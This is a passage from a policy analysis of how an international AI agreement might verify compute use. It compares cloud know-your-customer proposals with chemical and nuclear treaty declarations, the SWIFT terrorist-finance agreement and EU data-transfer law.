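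Under the same advice, units should avoid "fishing expeditions" and ask only for what they need. A treaty body bound by this rule could ask about one laboratory but could not request a list of every foreign customer above a certain size, so it would need a separate right to receive threshold reports. The Egmont Group is preparing a plan that could require more systematic exchange, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *Egmont Group looks ahead to more systematic information exchange*.

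### The loosening of late 2026

In November 2026 FinCEN proposed less frequent ownership checks and withdrew a 2020 plan for cross-border payments. The plan would have required banks to collect and pass on identifying information for much smaller payments across the US border, and would have extended this duty to cryptocurrency. Banks currently keep records of transfers of $3,000 or more. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* calls the plan controversial. The withdrawal suggests that a rule covering small cross-border API customers would also meet strong resistance.

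On 17 November FinCEN proposed that banks should no longer have to ask a company for its beneficial owners every time it opens another account, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). The rule would make permanent the temporary relief that banks already have. FinCEN says it wants to reduce the burden on banks, and the law firm agrees that collecting the same information again has little value and annoys customers. A cloud company could likewise check a laboratory once and reuse the result for the laboratory's other accounts, provided it asked again when the laboratory changed hands.

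The proposal also tightens some checks. It confirms that banks may ask about immigration status and permission to work when other risk factors justify it, and would stop them from accepting an individual taxpayer number in place of a Social Security number for a beneficial owner. Both changes follow an executive order by President Trump. Comments on the proposal are due by 19 January 2027. WilmerHale warns that a future administration might examine whether banks' information helped immigration enforcement. A foreign laboratory could reasonably fear that ownership data collected for an AI agreement would also be used for other purposes, unless the agreement limited its use.

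### From banks to computing

Microsoft had already suggested KYC rules for AI when Egan and Heim published their proposal in October 2023. Egan and Heim wanted American providers to check only customers who used enough computing in total to train a leading model. The threshold would start at the level needed for GPT-4 or Claude 2, and the government would review it regularly. Because a training run of that size cost tens of millions of dollars, the checks would affect few companies, and those companies could afford them.

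Providers would track each customer's chip-hours, with warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers either use far less computing than a leading model needs or use at least that much. A customer can create borderline cases by deliberately splitting a run.

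Egan and Heim suggested finding runs divided among providers through private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two providers compare customer lists and learn only which names appear on both. This would miss a laboratory that used a different shell company with each provider, unless the providers also compared beneficial owners. They also wanted the government to clarify that such sharing would not violate competition law.

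Providers would report customers who matched a government's "high-risk" profile. The suggested signs include unclear funding, a request for far more computing than leading models use, and strong ties to a "country of concern". The last sign would make the reports hard to use under a treaty, because each government would choose its own countries of concern and its providers would mostly report its rivals' laboratories. The other two signs could apply equally to every party's laboratories.

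Heim and colleagues developed the idea in March 2024, after the Commerce Department published its much broader proposal. They proposed four roles for providers: protecting models from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and cutting off those who break the rules. Reporting is separate from these roles, and in many cases providers would keep the records and hand them over only when the law required it. They also wanted checks on large domestic customers, which would fill the largest gap in the department's proposal.

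Heim and colleagues noted that a cloud provider and its customer may both profit from a false report, a problem banks do not usually have. Google trains its models in its own data centres, and other developers have close financial ties to their cloud companies. Heim and colleagues called for more outside scrutiny in such cases and suggested that a whistleblower scheme could help. They also insisted that the rules should cover a company's use of its own chips, because otherwise a company could avoid them by having no customer.

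Both works recommend an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and lists countries that fail to apply them. To ease privacy disputes between allies, Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could report to the government of the customer's country, which would then share some of the information. This might work if a Dutch start-up were training a model without its government's knowledge. But if the government had arranged the secret training run, the report would go to the state that was breaking the agreement.

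The American government has since adopted parts of the model for a different purpose. Its chip rule of November 2026 combines a computing threshold with ownership checks, as Egan and Heim recommended, but requires a licence for large rentals to any Chinese company. Egan and Heim had proposed licences only for companies on an American blacklist. They advised against a blanket ban on Chinese access, partly because Chinese companies would turn to other suppliers or build their own capacity.

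Neither proposal covers distillation. Egan and Heim left running finished models to later work, and Heim and colleagues excluded ready-made model services. Both proposals depend on dangerous customers being few and large, but the distillation campaigns of 2026 used thousands of small accounts. An API company would have to search for such accounts the way a bank searches for money launderers, and would produce many more false alarms than a cloud company that examines its fifty largest customers.

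## Company declarations under the chemical and nuclear treaties

Since 1997, chemical companies have reported on their plants and trade, through their governments, to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Exporters of nuclear equipment supply data to the IAEA in a similar way. These two systems are a closer model for an AI agreement than bank reporting, which mainly serves criminal investigators. A serious weakness is that the exporting and importing governments' figures disagree for about 70 percent of the larger chemical transfers.

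### From a chemical plant to The Hague

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons but permits industrial chemicals that someone could turn into weapons. It therefore lists chemicals in three schedules, with stricter checks for those that pose a greater risk (OPCW, *Controlled Chemicals*). A fourth group covers large plants that make other organic chemicals, because companies could convert some of these plants to make weapons. The plant numbers come from OPCW (2025), the organisation's report on 2024.

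| Group | Example | Declare above (per year) | Plants declared | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Very small amounts | 28 | 28 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 457 | 229 | 42 |
| Schedule 3 | Triethanolamine, used in cosmetics | 30 tonnes | 400 | 374 | 10 |
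| Other organic chemicals | Urea, a fertiliser | 200 tonnes, or 30 for certain chemicals | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 |

Suppose a British plant made 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol in 2024 and sold 4 tonnes to an ink manufacturer in Germany. Early in 2025, the company would tell the British national authority where the plant is, who owns it, how much it made and exported, and for what purposes. The authority would combine this with other companies' figures and send the result to the OPCW within 90 days after the end of the year. The UK government submitted its declaration for 2024 on 18 March 2025.

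The OPCW would receive the plant's name and address but not the names of the seller and buyer. For trade, each government declares only how much of each chemical its companies exported to or imported from each country. American regulations require any company that exports or imports more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year to report it, but the government sends the OPCW only the national total.

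At 12 tonnes, the British plant would be above the 10-tonne level at which inspectors can visit. They would give 48 hours' notice, compare the declaration with the plant's records, and look for signs that it had made anything else. They can also take samples, as they did in six industrial inspections in 2024.

In 200 industrial inspections that year, the OPCW recorded no "uncertainties", the treaty's word for doubts that a government must clear up. But 11 inspections raised issues that needed further attention, and in 108 the inspectors recommended that the government add information to its declarations. Because of errors in declarations, inspectors also visited three plants that should not have been open to inspection. At Schedule 3 plants, OPCW (2023) found errors in names, addresses, owners and the number of plants on a site. Governments that make mistakes about the owners of fixed chemical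 plants will also make them about the owners of cloud customers.

Inspections are also rare for most plants. At the 2024 rate, the OPCW would inspect a plant in the largest group once every 32 years on average, and a Schedule 2 plant every five or six years. In most years, the OPCW therefore receives only a declaration from a plant.

### When exporter and importer disagree

The 4 tonnes of thiodiglycol should appear in both the British and German declarations. The OPCW counts a discrepancy if one government declares more than the threshold and the other declares nothing, or if their figures differ by more than the threshold.

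For 2023, governments declared 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between member states. Of these, 807 were above the threshold, and 567 of those, or 70 percent, had discrepancies, which involved 89 countries. The rate was nearly the same in 2019, at 71 percent (581 of 817), according to the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022).

The record is better for Schedule 1 chemicals. Both governments declared 28 of the 29 transfers in 2023, and only the receiving government declared the other. Both must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before each transfer of these chemicals, so they have usually agreed on the details beforehand. The transfers are also easier to track because there are so few. Rentals of tens of thousands of AI chips at a time would probably be rare enough for governments to handle in the same way.

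The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) describes the usual causes of disagreement. Most would have an equivalent in computing.

| Cause | In chemical trade | Possible equivalent for rented chips |
|---|---|---|
| Units | One government uses tonnes and the other kilograms | One counts servers and the other counts the eight chips in each |
| Wrong item | A clerk records one listed chemical as another | A provider records H200s as H100s |
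| Mixtures | One government counts the whole mixture, the other only the listed chemical | One counts every rented chip, the other only those used for training |
| Year end | A shipment leaves in December and arrives in January | A provider bills in January for work done in December |
| Wrong country | The exporter names a country that the chemical only passed through | The provider names the country of a reseller |
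| Missing declaration | A government does not know about goods in its free port | A government does not know that a local company rents chips abroad |

Even punctuation can cause a discrepancy, since "1,500 tonnes" means one and a half tonnes in some countries and fifteen hundred in others.

Many of these discrepancies are simple mistakes. But according to the OPCW's *Survey on the Implementation of National Measures* (2017), the most common causes that governments found for the 2015 discrepancies were differences in national rules and in how governments collected data. In some countries, for example, customs officers may have no authority to give trade data to the office that makes the declaration.

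A government can undercount its trade in a chemical if it applies the reporting threshold to each company instead of to the national total. In one of the OPCW's examples, the importing country declares 2.6 tonnes of a chemical and the exporting country only 1.2 tonnes. The other 1.4 tonnes came from small exporters who did not have to report because each exported less than the 1-tonne threshold. Computing would go unreported in the same way if three cloud companies each rented out slightly less than the reporting level.

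The remedy is to collect figures from companies below the treaty's threshold as well, and apply the threshold only to the total. The United Kingdom has no minimum for Schedule 2 and 3 declarations, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025). But if its trading partner ignores small shipments, the two countries' figures may not match. Governments in an AI agreement would have to use the same rule, even if that rule was slightly worse.

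They would also have to agree on what counts as an import. Chemical exporters and importers did not share a definition until 2008, when the member states adopted one for declarations, as the WTO explains. That definition is based on the physical movement of the chemical, but nothing physically moves when computing is rented. Malaysia could reasonably declare the customer as either Singaporean or Chinese if a Beijing laboratory's subsidiary in Singapore rents chips in Johor. Using the location of the ultimate parent, as the American chip rule of November 2026 does, would settle this if everyone adopted it.

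### How much a discrepancy reveals

With so many honest discrepancies, the OPCW can learn little from the mere fact that two figures differ. Suppose that a government is hiding something in one transfer out of 100, and that this always causes a discrepancy. If 70 percent of the honest transfers have discrepancies too, the probability that a given discrepancy involves concealment is

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.70) ≈ 1.4 percent.

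That is hardly more than the 1 percent the OPCW would have assumed before comparing the figures. If only 2 percent of honest transfers had discrepancies, the probability would be about 34 percent, enough to justify an inquiry every time. Reducing clerical errors may therefore help a treaty body catch more cheating than hiring more inspectors would.

The calculation does not account for the size of the discrepancy. A government that declares nothing when another says it rented out 30,000 chips would need to explain itself more urgently than one whose figure was 200 chips too low. The OPCW's system already drops differences below the threshold, but an honest error can still be very large, for example when someone confuses kilograms with tonnes.

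The OPCW writes to both governments about a discrepancy and asks them to find the cause. A government can reply that it found no error in its figures, which leaves the discrepancy unresolved. The treaty also lets governments seek clarification through the OPCW's Executive Council, but none had done so by the 2023 review. Discrepancies and the role of customs were on the agenda at the annual meeting of national authorities in November 2024 (OPCW, 2025).

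Some declarations also arrive late. In 2024, 76 of the 102 countries that submitted annual declarations met the deadline. OPCW (2026) reports that 76 countries met it the following year too. The OPCW can compare two countries' figures only when it has both, so a late declaration delays the check on all of that country's trading partners. A month's delay matters little for a plant that makes the same chemical every year, but a training run might end before the comparison begins.

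### Keeping companies' secrets

A competitor could learn a lot from a plant's output, its equipment and the purposes of its products. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* therefore requires the organisation to classify data by sensitivity, using the same criteria for everyone. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces another rule, that the OPCW may require only the minimum information it needs.

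The government that submits the data chooses its classification, and the OPCW and other member states must then protect the data at that level, according to OPCW (2008). The three levels are restricted, protected and highly protected. Even a country's identity can be classified. The OPCW's public report states that eight countries declared chemical weapons but names only seven, because the eighth asked the OPCW to treat its name as highly protected.

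OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last five years after they leave. Inspectors may ask only for information they need for their task, and may not record unrelated things they happen to see. If someone appears to have broken the rules, the Director-General must investigate and can discipline staff or, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution. A separate Confidentiality Commission settles disputes between a member state and the organisation. The commission's rules are part of the confidentiality policy in OPCW (2019).

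The OPCW is not liable for breaches of confidentiality by its staff, so a company whose formula leaked could not simply claim damages from it. An AI company would face the same problem, so before handing over any records it might want its own government to promise compensation.

Most of the confidentiality breaches on public record were small mistakes. Member states made 25 errors in handling confidential information in 2023 and 10 in 2024, after the OPCW had trained their officials. As a simple precaution, the OPCW asks governments that use ordinary email to explain a discrepancy involving another country to replace that country's name with a code.

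Deliberate attacks are a bigger danger. The OPCW reported many sophisticated phishing and malware attacks on its staff in 2024. In April 2018, Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers trying to hack the organisation's wireless network from a car parked near its headquarters. The OPCW's best-known leak came from inside the organisation. In 2019, an internal engineering assessment of a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, became public, and the OPCW said the following year that two former inspectors had breached their confidentiality duties.

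The two incidents suggest that a treaty body's files attract spies and that its staff may disagree strongly enough to leak them, though neither incident was about a chemical company's trade secrets. A list of every laboratory training a large model, with dates and locations, would be at least as attractive a target.

### Nuclear equipment and the importer's confirmation

The IAEA's older agreements mainly cover nuclear material. Its *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997) also requires information about research, manufacturing and trade in equipment. It lists the equipment in detail, from whole reactors to parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium.

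An exporting state reports every quarter what equipment its companies have sent abroad, how much, when, and where the buyer intends to use it. The importing state makes no routine report and has to confirm the exporter's information only if the IAEA asks. This system produces less paperwork and fewer accidental discrepancies than the chemical one, but the IAEA may not notice an exporter's omission because it has no importer's list to check against.

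This reporting is also slow. Suppose a Canadian company ships reactor pumps to Romania on 1 January. Canada must report the sale within 60 days of the end of the quarter, by 30 May. If the IAEA asks Romania for confirmation that same day, Romania has 60 days to reply, until 29 July. The pumps would still be in Romania, but a 90-day training run that began on 1 January would have ended four months earlier.

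The protocol requires a state to report any export of more than ten tonnes of uranium for non-nuclear purposes. To prevent splitting, the state must also report smaller shipments to the same country if they total more than ten tonnes in a year. A cloud rule could apply to a customer's combined rentals in the same way.

The exporting government reports a graphite shipment only if it decides that the buyer will use the graphite in a reactor. This keeps a great deal of ordinary trade out of the reports, but it also lets a government leave out a shipment by accepting a false explanation. An AI agreement that covered only chips rented for training would depend on the same kind of judgement.

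States must declare relevant research that they fund, authorise or control, but for certain sensitive research by others on their territory, they need only make "every reasonable effort" to provide the information. Most large AI training runs are private, so a treaty with the same distinction would apply the weaker reporting duty to most of them.

### Inspectors in a room full of trade secrets

The IAEA is not allowed to check all these declarations "mechanistically or systematically". If it finds an inconsistency, it must normally let the state explain it before asking to visit, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. It usually has to give at least 24 hours' notice and its reasons.

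The state can then ask for managed access, under which it and the IAEA agree on how inspectors can do their work without seeing certain things. A manufacturer might cover a new machine, switch off a screen or take inspectors around by a different route. The state may ask for this to protect trade secrets, maintain safety or keep knowledge about nuclear weapons from spreading. It can identify sensitive areas in its declaration, before inspectors arrive.

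Managed access arrangements must still let inspectors obtain credible assurance that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, so a company cannot cover something if inspectors have no other way to get that assurance.

In a data centre, inspectors could count chips and read power meters while the operator covered screens showing customers' names. This would protect most commercial secrets and still reveal whether the operator had declared too few chips. It would work less well if inspectors wanted to know what the chips were doing, because the best evidence would be the customer's code, which is also the secret the customer most wants to protect. Power draw and network traffic would reveal less about the customer's work but are less reliable evidence of training.

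### The bureau that collects for both treaties

BIS collects American companies' declarations under Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, with parts 710 to 722 covering the chemical treaty and parts 781 to 786 covering the IAEA protocol. The 1998 law that implements the chemical treaty lets the government require declarations from private companies and admit inspectors to their sites, as *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* explains.

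For nuclear exports, a company completes form AP-13, and the government passes the information to the IAEA. If the IAEA asks the United States to confirm an import, the company that received the equipment completes form AP-14, which is listed in a BIS handbook. BIS therefore already knows how to collect this information from both exporters and importers.

The 1998 law also protects what companies disclose. Under section 404, the public cannot use the Freedom of Information Act to obtain confidential business information that the government received under the treaty. Officials may give this information to the OPCW under the Confidentiality Annex, but an official who deliberately discloses it without authority can go to prison for up to five years. Section 103 lets a company sue the United States over wrongs by OPCW inspectors, which partly makes up for the OPCW's own lack of liability.

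A similar law would give a treaty body legal access to providers' reports, which the 2024 proposal did not do. It might not reassure foreign customers, however, because Section 404 also lets officials pass business information to other federal agencies to enforce other laws. If an AI statute copied that exception, BIS, which describes its mission as ensuring both export control and "treaty compliance", could use a treaty report about a Chinese laboratory's chip rental in its own export-control investigation.

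The United States has also kept some control over what the IAEA sees. The five nuclear-weapon states choose which parts of the model protocol to accept, and the American version lets the government exclude activities of direct national security significance. A government that regards its leading AI laboratories as a security asset would probably demand the same right. If every major AI power had that right, an AI treaty might cover only the models that raise little concern.

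### What would change with computing

Syria's case shows how much a government can leave out of a declaration. Syria declared its chemical weapons in 2013 and had amended the declaration 20 times by the end of 2024, adding a production plant and four research sites. Of the 26 issues the OPCW had raised, 19 were still open. The sites were military, and no foreign company had reported anything about them. By contrast, when computing is rented abroad, a second government would also have figures to declare.

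However, the two governments' figures would be less independent of each other than in chemical trade. A German ink manufacturer can weigh the thiodiglycol when it arrives, and an inspector can test what is left in the drum. A customer who rents chips usually learns how many chip-hours it used from the provider's bill. If both governments took their figures from that bill, the figures would agree even if the bill was wrong. Comparing the figures would still expose a government that had declared nothing.

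National totals would also protect cloud companies' sales figures less well than those of chemical exporters. If forty chemical exporters sell to Germany, their combined sales reveal little about any one of them. In a country with a single large cloud company, the national total would be that company's sales figure. A total alone could not show whether a foreign country's computing went to one laboratory training a large model or to a thousand small firms, so the treaty body would soon have to ask for the customers' names.

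The number of transactions is a further obstacle for model APIs. Each of the 1,613 chemical transfers of 2023 was a yearly total for one chemical between two countries, and officials could in principle discuss every one. The distillation campaigns alone involved many millions of exchanges. API accounts may also belong to individuals, so a detailed declaration would contain personal data, unlike chemical companies' trade figures.

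Governments could avoid this by declaring only how many tokens each country's customers had used. But the provider would have to assign every account to a country. MiniMax's requests through its shell company would have counted towards the country where that company claimed to be, and the Chinese and American totals might still have matched.

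## The SWIFT agreement and the trust of foreign customers

SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, is a Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks. When a baker in Lyon pays a flour mill in Canada, the mill's bank may receive a SWIFT message with the payer's name, the amount and the account to be credited. In 2005 SWIFT handled 2.5 billion messages for 7,800 institutions in more than 200 countries, according to EPIC, an American privacy group. The US Treasury has obtained some of these messages since 2001, at first in secret and later under a treaty with the European Union. A treaty that used cloud and API companies' records would raise many of the same objections as the Treasury's access does, because those records also identify people and reveal their business.

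### From secret orders to a treaty

Until the end of 2009, SWIFT stored its messages on two identical servers, one in Europe and one in the United States. Shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began ordering the company to hand over messages from the American server for its Terrorist Finance Tracking Program (European Commission, *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement*, 2022). Because the servers were identical, the Treasury could order SWIFT to hand over messages about payments between other countries, such as one from Lyon to Toronto.

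The Treasury received far more than the records of suspects, partly for a technical reason. John Snow, then Treasury Secretary, said that SWIFT could not search its messages for particular people, so it offered the government all its transaction records (Privacy International, *Pulling a Swift one?*). By 2003 banks using the network were asking how long this would go on, a former official told the Los Angeles Times (2006). SWIFT's executives also wanted more than oral assurances, and the programme gained further safeguards.

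Three American newspapers revealed the programme on 23 June 2006. That November the Article 29 Working Party (2006), which brought together the EU's national privacy regulators, concluded that SWIFT had sent the data for years "without effective legal grounds" and without independent control. SWIFT rejected this and complained, in *Global solution needed to balance data privacy concerns with security*, that the regulators had turned down its repeated requests for a meeting.

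SWIFT then divided its storage into European and American zones, and from 1 January 2010 an order for the American server no longer produced messages kept only in Europe. EU governments had signed an interim agreement on 30 November 2009 to restore the Treasury's access. The next day, the Lisbon Treaty gave the European Parliament the power to block such agreements, and the Parliament used it on 11 February 2010, despite pressure from Hillary Clinton, the Secretary of State, and Timothy Geithner, the Treasury Secretary. Members rejected the agreement by 378 votes to 196, with 31 abstentions, over concerns about privacy, proportionality and reciprocity, according to Statewatch's *European Parliament votes down SWIFT agreement with the USA*.

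Five months later the Parliament consented to a revised version, which took effect on 1 August 2010.

### How the agreement limits the Treasury

The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the conclusion of the Agreement between the European Union* (2010) contains the agreed text. In its request, the Treasury must name the categories of data it wants, explain why it needs them, and ask for as little data as possible. It may not ask for data on the Single Euro Payments Area, which covers ordinary euro transfers within Europe. Europol, the EU's police agency, checks the request. Once Europol approves it, the request is legally binding in both Europe and the United States, and SWIFT sends the data.

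The Treasury then holds a large store of messages, mostly about people nobody suspects. Its analysts may search the store only if they already have evidence connecting someone to terrorism or its financing. For example, an analyst who has evidence that a man in Marseille sent money to an armed group can search for his name after recording that evidence. She may not run a program across the whole store to find unusual payment patterns, because the agreement forbids data mining.

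Independent overseers can examine each search as it happens, ask for a better justification, and block the search. The European Commission appoints one of them, subject to American agreement and a security clearance, and the others work for SWIFT.

The Treasury has to delete within five years any messages that no search has extracted. It can use the results only against terrorism, and it normally needs an EU member state's consent before giving a third country information about that state's citizens or residents. European police can ask the Treasury to run searches for them. Either side can suspend the agreement at once if the other breaks it, and the safeguards continue to apply to data already delivered.

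These rules would suit reports on the largest cloud customers better than searches for distillation campaigns. A cloud company can search its own billing records, so it could report its few largest customers without sharing other customers' details. Finding a distillation campaign means comparing thousands of small accounts. A treaty body that did this itself would need a store of customer data like the Treasury's and permission to search it in ways the SWIFT agreement forbids. If the API company compared the accounts and reported only the groups it found, honest customers' data could stay with the company.

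### What the reviews found

In November 2010 Europol's supervisory body inspected the first four American requests and found them too abstract to judge whether they were as narrow as possible. Treasury officials had also explained some of them orally, which left no record to inspect, according to EDRi's *Implementation of the SWIFT agreement under review* (2011). Alexander Alvaro, the Parliament's lead member on the agreement, said he and his colleagues felt "betrayed". An EU delegation concluded in a separate review that both sides had implemented all the relevant elements. Europol introduced a new procedure in March 2011.

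The transfers stayed large even after the paperwork improved. In 2015 the same supervisory body still described a "massive, regular, data transfer" that was in tension with the duty to keep requests narrow (quoted in Statewatch's *Report on the Europol's implementation of the TFTP agreement*). The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2019), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, found that Europol handled the requests well overall. But Europol had not seen the annual American analysis of which countries and message types were useful, so it had to rely on what the Treasury told it. The EDPS also found that nobody checked whether Europol and SWIFT had received the same request.

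The 2022 review covers the three years to November 2021. Europol received 33 requests in that time, took two days on average to check each one, and never needed to ask for more information. The European Commission credits the improved documentation. That may be right, but Europol may also have checked less closely because it almost always agreed to the requests.

There is stronger evidence of the overseers' work. Treasury analysts ran 29,807 searches. The overseers checked every search within one working day, questioned 697, and blocked 114, or about one in 260, because the search terms were too broad. The visiting reviewers examined 20 searches they had picked at random and found no breach, although the Treasury withheld some details of ongoing investigations.

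Deletion worked less well. In September 2020 the Treasury discovered that it had accidentally kept messages for more than five years in a copy made while moving its storage. Analysts could not search that copy, and the Treasury deleted it within a week. A larger gap is that a message counts as extracted once an analyst opens it, and the five-year limit then no longer applies, even if she closes it after a few seconds. Analysts close most of the messages they open that quickly, and the reviewers received no assurance that the Treasury ever deletes them. The Treasury was working on software to fix this.

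The agreement also lets people ask, through their national privacy regulator, whether the Treasury has respected their rights. Nobody had done so by the 2022 review. People had little reason to ask, because they would not learn from the reply whether the Treasury held their data. Most had probably never heard of the procedure, so the lack of requests is weak evidence of whether they trusted the programme.

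European police found it more useful. The table shows how many searches they and other EU authorities requested in each review period.

| Review | Months covered | European requests | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (2011) | 6 | 15 | 2.5 |
| Second (2012) | 20 | 94 | 4.7 |
| Third (2014) | 17 | 70 | 4.1 |
| Fourth (2016) | 22 | 192 | 8.7 |
| Fifth (2019) | 35 | 402 | 11.5 |
| Sixth (2022) | 36 | 508 | 14.1 |

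In the last period the replies contained 47,845 leads, though 202 of the requests produced none. The Treasury volunteered another 10,884 leads. The European Commission concludes that the programme is a key tool against terrorism and cites, among other examples, the investigation of an attack in Vienna.

The evidence for this is mostly examples the Treasury selected, some of them classified. American officials often do not hear from European police whether a lead was useful, the same problem GAO found with bank reports. The Treasury also refuses to publish detailed figures on how many messages it receives, because it believes terrorists could use them to work out which routes to avoid. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the number of useful leads with the number of people whose payment records the Treasury holds.

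### European law on handing data abroad

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, restricts the transfer of personal data to other countries. Personal data includes the names of a company's beneficial owners and the IP address from which an employee logs in, but not the number of chip-hours the company rents. A report of the kind proposed in 2024 would contain both the names and the IP addresses.

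A company can normally send personal data out of the EU if the European Commission has decided that the destination protects data adequately (Article 45). Without such a decision, the company can use safeguards such as standard contractual clauses, in which the recipient promises to protect the data (Article 46). The law also allows narrow exceptions, such as transfers for important reasons of public interest.

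Article 48 deals with demands from foreign authorities. Suppose an American agency orders a cloud company to disclose a French customer's records held by its Irish subsidiary. A European court may recognise or enforce that order only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance, between the United States and the EU or the member state. The article still allows transfers on other grounds. Under guidelines that the EU's privacy regulators adopted in 2025, the subsidiary would need both a lawful basis for disclosing the records and a valid ground for sending them abroad.

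A company that gets this wrong can be fined up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the 2024 proposal, it would also have faced a fine for failing to report. Moving the records to Europe, as SWIFT did, would not necessarily resolve the conflict, because the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets US authorities demand data that an American provider controls, even if it is stored abroad.

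An AI treaty could supply the agreement that Article 48 requires. It would still have to protect the data after the transfer, even if the treaty body had its offices in The Hague, because the GDPR's transfer rules cover international organisations as well as foreign countries.

### Schrems II and the Data Privacy Framework

Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, has twice persuaded the EU's Court of Justice to strike down an arrangement for sending data to the United States. The court struck down Safe Harbour in 2015 and its successor, Privacy Shield, in July 2020, in the judgment known as Schrems II. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) summarises both rulings as finding that American surveillance did not meet EU standards of privacy and redress.

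In Schrems II the court objected that American surveillance programmes were not limited to what was strictly necessary, and that Europeans could not take a complaint to an independent court. It left standard contractual clauses in place, but a company that uses them must check whether the law of the destination country lets the authorities override the contract, and stop the transfer if it does.

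The EU-US Data Privacy Framework replaced Privacy Shield in 2023. It includes a new American body, the Data Protection Review Court, to hear Europeans' complaints about surveillance. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework. He argued that the review court was not independent and that American intelligence agencies could collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. Because he sued directly, instead of having a national court refer the question, he also had to show that the framework affected him personally (EU Law Analysis, 2025).

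The General Court dismissed Philippe Latombe's case against the Data Privacy Framework on 3 September 2025. He appealed on 31 October, asking the Court of Justice to set aside the judgment and annul the framework (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, 2025). The appeal was still pending on 19 November 2026, according to Duball's *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (2026).

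A newer dispute concerns the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the promises that American companies make under the framework. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US Supreme Court upheld the president's removal of an FTC commissioner without cause. The EU's privacy regulators asked the European Commission in July to review the framework, because the 2023 decision refers explicitly to the FTC's independence. Schrems's organisation titled its comment *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, and Duball reports that he was drafting a new challenge but had not filed it. American and European officials both say that the ruling has no practical effect. The Commission's representative added that it mainly concerns the commercial side of the framework and does not affect the rules on government access.

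More than 3,700 organisations take part in the framework. If the court annulled it, they would have to use standard clauses and repeat the check that Schrems II requires. That check would also have to cover any new American duty to report foreign customers. A European company's lawyers would want to know who could read the reports, for what purposes, and where the customer could complain.

### Identity records and the text of requests

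Customers' names and chip-hours are commercially sensitive, but the text of API requests can expose far more.

A hospital in Vienna might use an American model to summarise patients' notes. Its account record would contain the hospital's name, an administrator's email address and a payment method, but its requests would contain diagnoses. A law firm's requests may include a client's confession, and an engineer's may include the design of an unreleased engine. Most of the people mentioned in these requests, like Xiaomi's users, have never dealt with the API company.

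European law treats customers' names and the text of their requests differently. The GDPR gives extra protection to data about health, political opinions, religion and sex life, any of which can appear in a request. In the first Schrems judgment, the Court of Justice held that a law giving authorities generalised access to the content of electronic communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. A government can defend an ordinary restriction on privacy as proportionate by showing that it is necessary and limited, but it cannot defend a law that compromises the essence of the right in this way. A treaty that sent inspectors the text of every request would therefore face a much greater risk in court than one that sent them only customers' names.

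Records can be sensitive even when they contain no content. The SWIFT agreement covers names, account numbers, addresses and national identification numbers, and its negotiators still added a clause on sensitive data, because a payment to a clinic or a trade union can reveal as much as a letter. IP addresses with times of access can likewise show when an employee works and where she travels. A count of requests reveals less, although a sudden increase from a law firm a week before a merger might still be informative.

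Storing text for longer also exposes more of it to theft. OpenAI keeps API text for up to 30 days by default, while the Treasury may keep SWIFT messages for five years. If a treaty required API companies to keep text for five years, a thief who broke in could take about sixty times as much of a steady customer's text. The customer would bear that risk even if no inspector ever read the text. A provider could instead preserve only the conversations in a suspected campaign and delete the rest on schedule, which would protect a customer such as a hospital unless the provider suspected it by mistake.

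### Whether foreign customers leave

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency obtained data from large American internet companies. That August ITIF, the think tank that later commented on the cloud proposal, estimated that the revelations would cost American cloud companies $21.5 billion to $35 billion in lost business over three years. The same month, an analyst at the research firm Forrester thought the loss could reach $180 billion across the wider industry.

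ITIF relied partly on a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Among respondents outside the United States, 10 percent had cancelled a project with an American provider and 56 percent said they were less likely to use one. ITIF assumed that American companies would lose 10 percent of the foreign market by 2016 for its lower figure, and 20 percent for its higher one. Both assumptions were about customers' future behavior, and people surveyed during a scandal may not act on their answers.

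Some customers did leave. The German government announced in 2014 that it would end a contract with the American telephone company Verizon. But Amazon's cloud revenue rose from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016. According to Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, European providers' share of their own cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and then stayed about the same. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had about 70 percent of that market in 2025.

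These figures make a mass departure very unlikely, though American companies might have grown even faster without the disclosures. The figures for European market share also begin only in 2017. In 2015 ITIF said that American companies' losses would probably far exceed $35 billion, but it had no count of customers who had left.

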